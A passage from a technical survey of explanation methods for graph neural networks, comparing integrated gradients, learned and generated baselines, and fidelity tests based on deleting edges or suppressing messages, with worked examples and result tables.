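In a network with several layers, IG opens all the gates together. At position $\alpha$, information that crosses one edge is scaled by $\alpha$, and information that crosses three is scaled by $\alpha^3$. Halfway along the line, these factors are 0.5 and 0.125. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that IG therefore systematically underestimates the contribution of information that travels far.

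This matters in a constructed example where the output is the sum of a one-edge route and a three-edge route, each contributing 1. IG gives 1 to the single edge and $\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=1/3$ to each edge of the longer route, although removing any one of those three edges would lose that route's whole contribution. The three edges' scores still add up to the route's full 1.

Now suppose the output can't exceed 1, so either route alone is enough to reach that limit. The output is $\alpha+\alpha^3$ until it reaches 1 at $\alpha\approx0.68$, then stays flat. The short route gets 0.68 of the credit and the long one 0.32, even though the two are interchangeable in the intact graph. The long route gets less because most of its signal would arrive after the output levels off.

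Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a similar pattern in a three-layer question-answering network, which originally answered 59.0% of questions correctly.

| Layer | Accuracy after dropping all its edges | Share of IG scores | Share of GraphMask scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 33.1% | 11.3% | 51.6% |
| Middle | 41.6% | 33.0% | 28.8% |
| Top | 52.0% | 55.7% | 19.6% |

IG gave the least credit to the layer whose removal lowered accuracy the most. This is evidence against its scores, but the accuracies are not a clean measure of importance either. In another test, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every edge that GraphMask had kept, in all layers, and accuracy was still 45.2%. Dropping the bottom layer alone lowered it to 33.1%, so lost information can't explain that whole fall. Dropping one layer probably also gave the layers above it unfamiliar inputs.

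*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses partly present edges by training a surrogate model to handle the weighted graphs that continuous masks create, because the original model was trained on unweighted graphs. How accurate the explanation is then depends on how closely the surrogate matches the original model.

### What a learned baseline gains and what it hides

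The gain is easiest to measure in language models. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaced individual model components with constants and measured how much the loss rose on a language task. The mean increase was 0.0584 with zero, 0.0405 with the component's mean, and 0.0035 with a learned constant. *MIB* (2025) describes the training as starting from the mean and adjusting the constant to minimise the loss, so a low figure is expected. But no constant carries information about the particular input, so about 94% of the increase with zero came from the choice of constant rather than from losing what the component had computed.

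A learned baseline has a disadvantage on graphs, because the learned message can stand in for the structure we want to explain. For example, a network can count a node's neighbours by summing messages of 1 from each of them. GraphMask can then learn $b=1$ and close every gate without changing any output. All the edges look unnecessary, even though the output is the number of edges. IG with suppressed messages as the baseline would give each edge a score of 1.

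Schlichtkrull and colleagues count an edge as superfluous even if the network needs it for normalisation. A closed gate therefore means that a fixed vector can replace the edge's message, but the network might still give a different output if the edge had never existed.

A comparison with $b$ is also harder to explain than a comparison with "no message", because $b$ is whatever vector helped to close the most gates on the training graphs. In the question-answering network, GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. Across five training runs, agreement on which edges to keep had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is good, but different runs can still give different explanations of the same prediction.

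GraphMask did poorly in a later benchmark. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) measured how often removing edges in an explanation's order lowered the output more than removing them in random order. For node classification, GraphMask scored 0.43 and IG 0.87, and they advise against using GraphMask. Ties count as failures, so a score below 0.5 is not necessarily worse than random. The benchmark also deletes edges outright, which GraphMask's learned messages are meant to avoid. Each GraphMask explanation took 3.4 seconds on average, which suggests that the gates were fitted separately for each explanation, the setting with hindsight bias. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer* starts each baseline vector at small random values, which may also make results vary between runs.

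One can also learn a replacement for atoms. *VINCENT* (Chuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions about whether two drugs work better together. It masks groups of atoms in both drugs with a learned neutral vector, adjusts the representations of nearby atoms, and leaves the bonds in place. Chuang and colleagues train the vector and the adjustment once, with the predictor frozen, so both can be added to an existing network, whereas McCloskey and colleagues had to retrain the network itself to make blank molecules neutral. On average, VINCENT recovered 83% of the atoms in regions that the literature identifies as relevant, compared with 50% for IG. But Chuang and colleagues did not compare the learned vector with zeros, and simpler versions of their method that used the same masking reached only 59% and 65%. The rest of the improvement must come from how VINCENT groups the atoms.

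### Generated replacements

Another approach replaces the masked part with a different but realistic structure. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) presents ProxyExplainer, which generates graphs that resemble the training data. It does this with two auto-encoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input.

Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, do this for molecules and provide unusually direct evidence about zeros. They took pairs of molecules with a shared part, choosing those for which a GIN's solubility predictions differed most, and masked everything outside that part. If masking hid the rest completely, the network would give both molecules the same prediction.

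| Masking | Mean difference, one attachment point | Mean difference, several attachment points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Features set to zero | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Fragments from CReM | 1.68 | 1.32 |

With one attachment point, zeroing the features left about three quarters of the original difference. After zeroing, the two molecules differ almost only in the number and arrangement of their blank atoms, so most of the remaining difference must come from structure. These pairs are extreme, so the effect is probably smaller for typical molecules. Still, the effect worked out by hand in the path-and-triangle example also appears in a trained molecular network.

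CReM, which did better, fills the gap with fragments that occur in the same chemical surroundings in a database. The comparison isn't quite even, because CReM produced valid molecules for only 88% of the pairs with one attachment point and 53% of those with several, while zeroing works for every pair. The remaining difference of 1.68 is surprising because both molecules in such a pair leave the same shared part to complete. It probably reflects which fragments CReM happened to draw.

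A generated baseline measures a fragment's importance relative to what else could plausibly take its place, so the result depends on the generator. If nearly every fragment that fits has the same effect on the prediction, the original will seem unimportant, even if the molecule could not have the property without something in that position. Janisiów and colleagues also note that CReM works poorly with more than two attachment points, and that DiffLinker, the other generator they tested, often produces chemically infeasible molecules. Both require running the network on several replacements for each masked part.

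## Tests that score an explanation by removing parts

Different baselines give different attributions, and one way to compare them is to remove the parts each attribution scores highest and see which removal makes the network's output fall most. However, the network needs some input in place of the removed parts, so the test also depends on a baseline. An attribution may do well only because it uses the same baseline as the test.

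### How the test's baseline picks the winner

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem on a linear model, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, using a score called Deletion. Deletion replaces the features one at a time, starting with the one the attribution method ranks highest, and adds up the model's outputs after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a lower sum is better.

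Suppose the test replaces features with zero. Removing feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, and the output stays lower in all later steps. With $d$ features, the first drop therefore counts $d$ times, the second $d-1$ times, and the last once. If $u_k$ is the $k$-th feature removed,

$$\text{Deletion}=d\,f(x)-\sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,w_{u_k}x_{u_k}.$$

By the rearrangement inequality, the sum on the right is largest when the products $w_ix_i$ are in decreasing order. These products are the IG attributions with a zero baseline, and multiplying the input by the gradient gives the same scores, so both methods are optimal in this test. Saliency is generally not optimal because it ranks features by the gradient $w_i$ alone.

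In a second test, Picard and colleagues add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each selected feature and conclude that Saliency is now optimal. The noise changes the expected output by $w_i/2$, whatever the value of $x_i$, so the best order depends only on the weights. But their proof has a sign error. The noise raises each feature on average, so starting with the lowest weights gives the lowest score, and this is the reverse of Saliency's order. Saliency would be optimal if the noise lay between −1 and 0.

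The function $f=3x_1+x_2$ has an output of 8 at the input $(1,5)$. Saliency ranks feature 1 first because its gradient is 3, compared with 1 for feature 2. IG with a zero baseline ranks feature 2 first because it attributes 5 of the output to that feature and 3 to feature 1.

| What the test does to a feature | Deletion score, feature 1 first | Deletion score, feature 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 5 | **3** |
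| Sets it to its value in the baseline (0, 4) | **9** | 11 |
| Adds noise between 0 and 1 (expected score) | 19.5 | **18.5** |
| Adds noise between −1 and 0 (expected score) | **12.5** | 13.5 |

The second row follows a general rule for linear models. If the test replaces features with the values of some baseline $x'$, the best order is by $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, which is the IG attribution with that same baseline. IG is therefore optimal with a zero baseline when the test uses zeros and with a mean baseline when it uses means, so we can't use the test to choose between baselines.

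If a test uses the same baseline as the attribution method, it can also miss the method's errors. For example, a test that replaces embeddings with zeros would appear to confirm IG's score of zero for the oxygen in the hand-set fluorine and carbonyl network. Tests that only delete edges also cannot reward an explanation for finding that a prediction would change if an edge were added or a feature altered. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), which searches for small changes that alter a network's prediction, points out that some predictions change only in these ways.

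Networks are not linear, so using the same baseline for the attribution and the test doesn't guarantee a good score. In the comparison with graph-based IG, for example, the fidelity test replaced features with zeros, yet IG with a zero baseline had the lowest fidelity on all four synthetic datasets. But the choice of baseline still matters in trained networks. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the baseline used in the Deletion test.

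### Removing information without creating strange inputs

The reverse test, Insertion, starts from an image that contains only the baseline and restores the most important pixels first. It ranked the methods more consistently across baselines, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the Insertion score came from images unlike the training data. The consistency may reflect how the network handles such images more than how good the explanations are. Deletion starts from the intact photograph, so its score came mostly from images closer to the training data.

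They then looked for a baseline that removes information while keeping images similar to the training data. They measured information removal by how far the replacement lowered the network's logits, and similarity by the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. None of the standard baselines did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data. Many were also not neutral, since the network confidently assigned a class to images containing only the baseline.

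Realistic replacements can restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the missing background, it will probably paint more snow. A generator of molecular fragments could similarly put back a chemical group that often occurs in those surroundings.

Picard and colleagues instead optimised an image until the features entering the network's last layer were close to zero. This gave a better compromise than the standard baselines. Applying the method to graphs would require a separate optimisation for each graph and would leave the edges in place.

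### A crossed experiment on edges

Researchers who test edges have to specify whether they delete each edge or suppress the messages sent along it, because the two methods can give different outputs in a GCN or GATv2. Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by building edge rankings with each method and testing every ranking with both.

They used nine datasets for classifying whole graphs. Four were synthetic, four contained molecules, and one, Reddit-Binary, contained social networks. They tested 22 combinations of these datasets with three architectures (GIN, GCN and GATv2), omitting GATv2 for some datasets. For each combination they trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network.

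The attribution method was IG with a gate on each arc (one direction of an edge), placed before normalisation or attention for the deletion ranking and on the finished message for the suppression ranking. The test then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of arcs and recorded how far the logit of the originally predicted class fell. The area under this curve, $F$, is the fidelity score. Two differences summarise the results:

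$$C_{\text{del}}=F_{\text{del,del}}-F_{\text{sup,del}},\qquad C_{\text{sup}}=F_{\text{sup,sup}}-F_{\text{del,sup}}.$$

The first subscript gives the ranking and the second gives the test. $C_{\text{del}}$ is positive when the deletion ranking does better in the deletion test, and $C_{\text{sup}}$ is positive when the suppression ranking does better in the suppression test. Their sum measures how strongly the comparison between the rankings depends on the test.

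GIN served as a control, because the two kinds of removal should give identical outputs for it. Across the nine GIN combinations, the largest gap between the tests was 0.000009, which is rounding error. The networks for Tox21, a toxicity dataset, had learned to predict the same class for nearly every molecule, so Di Mauro and colleagues excluded them from the main comparison, which left 11 combinations with GCN or GATv2.

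| Dataset and network | $C_{\text{del}}$ | $C_{\text{sup}}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
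| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

In nine of the 11 combinations, each ranking scored higher in the test that matched it. In ten, the sum was positive, and its sign was the same for all ten random seeds. Completeness makes this result plausible, because the scores behind the deletion ranking add up to the effect of deleting every edge, and those behind the suppression ranking add up to the effect of suppressing every message. Each set of scores divides up the kind of change that the matching test measures. This doesn't guarantee that the matching ranking will score higher, because the test removes arcs in steps and stops at half of them, while IG opens all the gates together.

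In both exceptions, the suppression ranking had the higher average score in both tests. In Synth-Dist, the label depends on whether two copies of a house-shaped motif are close together or far apart. Its sum is still positive because the suppression ranking's lead was much larger in the suppression test. In BA-2Motifs, where the label depends on whether a graph contains a house or a cycle, the sum was 0.43 for two-layer networks and −0.92 for four-layer networks, and the 95% interval for the overall average included zero.

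The BA-2Motifs result also depends on removing arcs separately, which can leave the arc in the opposite direction in place. Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time adding the attributions of an edge's two arcs and removing both arcs together. Each ranking then did better in its matching test in all 11 combinations, and the BA-2Motifs sum rose to 0.33. This version seems more useful for molecules, since a chemist usually wants to know about a bond rather than one direction of it.

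The choice of output had a smaller effect. When they measured the predicted probability instead of the logit, the matching ranking still won both tests in nine combinations, but these included BA-2Motifs instead of SPMotif. When they used the margin, which compares the predicted class's logit with those of the other classes, the matching ranking won both tests in eight.

This is strong evidence that the form of removal can change which edge ranking looks better. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the datasets are not a random sample and the three GATv2 combinations all involve molecules. Di Mauro and colleagues also added datasets and chose the logit as the main output after an earlier, discarded run, but before they saw these results. The experiment doesn't compare feature baselines, but the same design would work for them. One could rank atoms once with zeros as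 the baseline and once with the mean atom, then test each ranking with both replacements.

### Less consistent results for GNNExplainer

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the comparison with two versions of GNNExplainer, one whose learned mask acts before normalisation and one whose mask acts on the message. Each ranking won the test that matched it in only four of the 11 combinations. In BA-MultiShapes, which had the largest effect with IG, each ranking lost its matching test.

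The comparison is hard to interpret partly because GNNExplainer starts from a random mask. Different starts on the same graph often gave weakly related rankings, and in a separate trial the rankings had not settled even after 1,600 rounds of optimisation. The comparison therefore reflects particular runs of GNNExplainer more than the method itself.

A simpler check avoids some of this problem by holding each ranking fixed and changing only the test. With the standard PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer, scores differed clearly between the two tests in seven of the 11 combinations. They were higher under suppression in five and higher under deletion in two. On BA-2Motifs, the score was higher under suppression when measured by the logit, but higher under deletion when measured by the probability. The choice of test therefore affects GNNExplainer's score too, but a matching test doesn't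 necessarily raise it.

### Retraining the network

Every form of removal also creates out-of-distribution inputs. A low output may then mean that the test removed important evidence, or only that the network was not trained on such graphs. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) describes a test on graphs made from images of handwritten digits, which scored explanations by how well the explanation alone preserved the prediction. An explanation that marked exactly the wrong edges scored best.

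To address this, they train the network further on the graphs with deleted edges. For each attribution method, they delete the 10% of edges it ranks highest from every training and test graph, fine-tune the network on the new training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the new test graphs. They repeat this for larger fractions. If the accuracy falls even after fine-tuning, the deleted edges contained information that the network couldn't get from the rest of the graph.

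Amara and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic graphs that contain either houses or grids. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell only when they deleted informative edges, whereas without it, accuracy fell even when they deleted the uninformative edges first. The procedure therefore corrects for unfamiliar inputs.

But testing with a fine-tuned network assumes that it uses the same evidence as the original. Suppose a toxic molecule contains two groups that each reveal its toxicity, and the original network uses only one. If we delete that group and fine-tune, the network can learn to use the other. The accuracy stays high, so a correct explanation of the original network looks useless. Such redundancy seems common in real data. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the fine-tuned network still reached 85% accuracy after half the edges were removed at random.

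This makes one of their main findings hard to interpret. They report that the edges chosen by IG and several other methods were no more informative than random ones. But on every dataset with known explanations except Benzene, deleting random edges had about as much effect as deleting the correct ones. If the correct explanation scores barely better than a random one, the test isn't sensitive enough to show that IG is poor.

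Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity* that retraining can also leak information about the labels. For example, if an explanation correctly marks the bonds of a nitro group in each toxic molecule, deleting them leaves a nitrogen without its oxygens. Fine-tuning can teach the network to treat that gap as a new sign of toxicity, and the sign becomes more reliable as the explanation improves.

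Fine-tuning does not settle how to remove an edge. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges with setting their weights to zero. Before fine-tuning, the three best methods differed between the two forms of removal on every dataset except Benzene. After fine-tuning, deletion lowered accuracy by around 0.1 and zero weights by around 0.01. They take this to mean that the network can still learn from the masked edges. The formulas suggest a reason. Their GIN uses GINEConv layers, in which a zero weight, like zeroed bond features, neither deletes the edge nor blocks its message.

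### Removing only a random part

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and removes fewer edges. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) delete each edge of the explanation with probability 0.1 and average the change in output over 50 random draws. For the version of the test that keeps the explanation, they keep each of the other edges with probability 0.9. The network therefore receives graphs that differ only slightly from real ones.

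Robust Fidelity was tested on four datasets with known explanations. Each test started from the correct explanation and made it gradually worse by dropping correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good removal score should fall as the errors increase, so the ideal rank correlation between the two is −1.

| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
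| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust Fidelity ordered the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the GIN on Tree-Grid, both it and ordinary fidelity ordered them exactly backwards. The researchers suspect that this GIN had learned the task poorly, which would be a problem with their reference as much as with the score.

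The method assumes that small removals reveal what larger ones would do. This can fail when edges back each other up. Suppose an explanation has two edges and the output falls from 1 to 0 only if both disappear. With a probability of 0.1 for each edge, both disappear in 1% of draws, so the expected drop is 0.01. Now take two minor edges that each lower the output by 0.1. Their expected drop is 0.02, which is higher. Removing everything would give drops of 1 and 0.2, the opposite order. (This example is an illustration, not a case from the paper.)

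### Fine-tuning on random gaps

F-Fidelity combines the two ideas. It fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on inputs with parts removed at random, and uses that copy to test every attribution method. Because the removal doesn't depend on any explanation, the pattern of missing parts can't reveal the labels, as it can when an explanation guides the removal.

The test then removes a random share of the explanation, as Robust Fidelity does, but never more than the copy encountered in training. If the input has $n$ parts, the explanation has $s$, and fine-tuning removed at most a fraction $\beta$ of the input, the share becomes

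$$\alpha=\min\!\Big(\alpha_{\text{orig}},\,\frac{\beta n}{s}\Big).$$

For a graph with 100 edges, an explanation of 40 edges, and $\beta=0.1$, a plan to remove half of the explanation would remove 20 edges, but the limit reduces this to 10.

To test the method, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to an existing explanation, assuming that more noise makes it worse. The removal score should again have a correlation of −1 with the intended ranking. With the attribution method GradCAM on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, F-Fidelity reached −0.60, while ordinary fidelity had 0.81, retraining 0.99 and Robust Fidelity 0.20. This was one of the harder cases. On one of the text datasets, all the methods they compared, including ordinary fidelity, were close to perfect.

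F-Fidelity's main experiments covered images, time series and text, so they don't show how well it works on graphs. Random gaps may also be a poor substitute for missing structure, since an explanation is often a connected group of atoms, while random deletion removes atoms scattered across the molecule. The fine-tuned copy is also a different network from the original, though all attribution methods are scored on the same copy. The analyst still has to decide what a gap contains. Fine-tuning on zeroed features adds those zeros to the network's training data, but it doesn't remove the edges around them.

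Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, move further from the original network by training new ones. They penalize the new networks for relying on nodes outside the explanation, then measure how much this improves accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of graph. They assume that the true cause of a label stays the same across those graphs. Their score may help chemists find real causes, but it is a poor test of attribution, because if IG correctly reveals that a network relies on a shortcut, that explanation should score badly.

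### Good scores for empty explanations

Fidelity scores can disagree even when the inputs resemble the training data. Suppose a molecule contains two copies of a toxic group, either of which is enough for the prediction, and an explanation identifies only one. The explanation looks perfect if the test keeps only that copy, because the prediction stays the same, but worthless if the test removes it, because the remaining copy also preserves the prediction.

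According to Di Mauro and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025) that such scores are not interchangeable. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026), Azzolin and colleagues constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model.

The earlier network that outputs "no" unless it detects boron shows one way this could happen. If an explanation for a "no" consists of one arbitrary carbon, keeping only that carbon leaves the probability unchanged, which is a perfect score. Every other carbon would score equally well, though none of them is a reason for the output.

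At the other extreme, an explanation can name the whole graph. Keeping every part leaves the input unchanged and removing every part changes it as much as possible, so the explanation can do well on both scores without showing which parts matter. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Robust Fidelity doesn't solve this problem, so they compare explanations of similar size. A size limit rules out the whole graph but still allows the single carbon.
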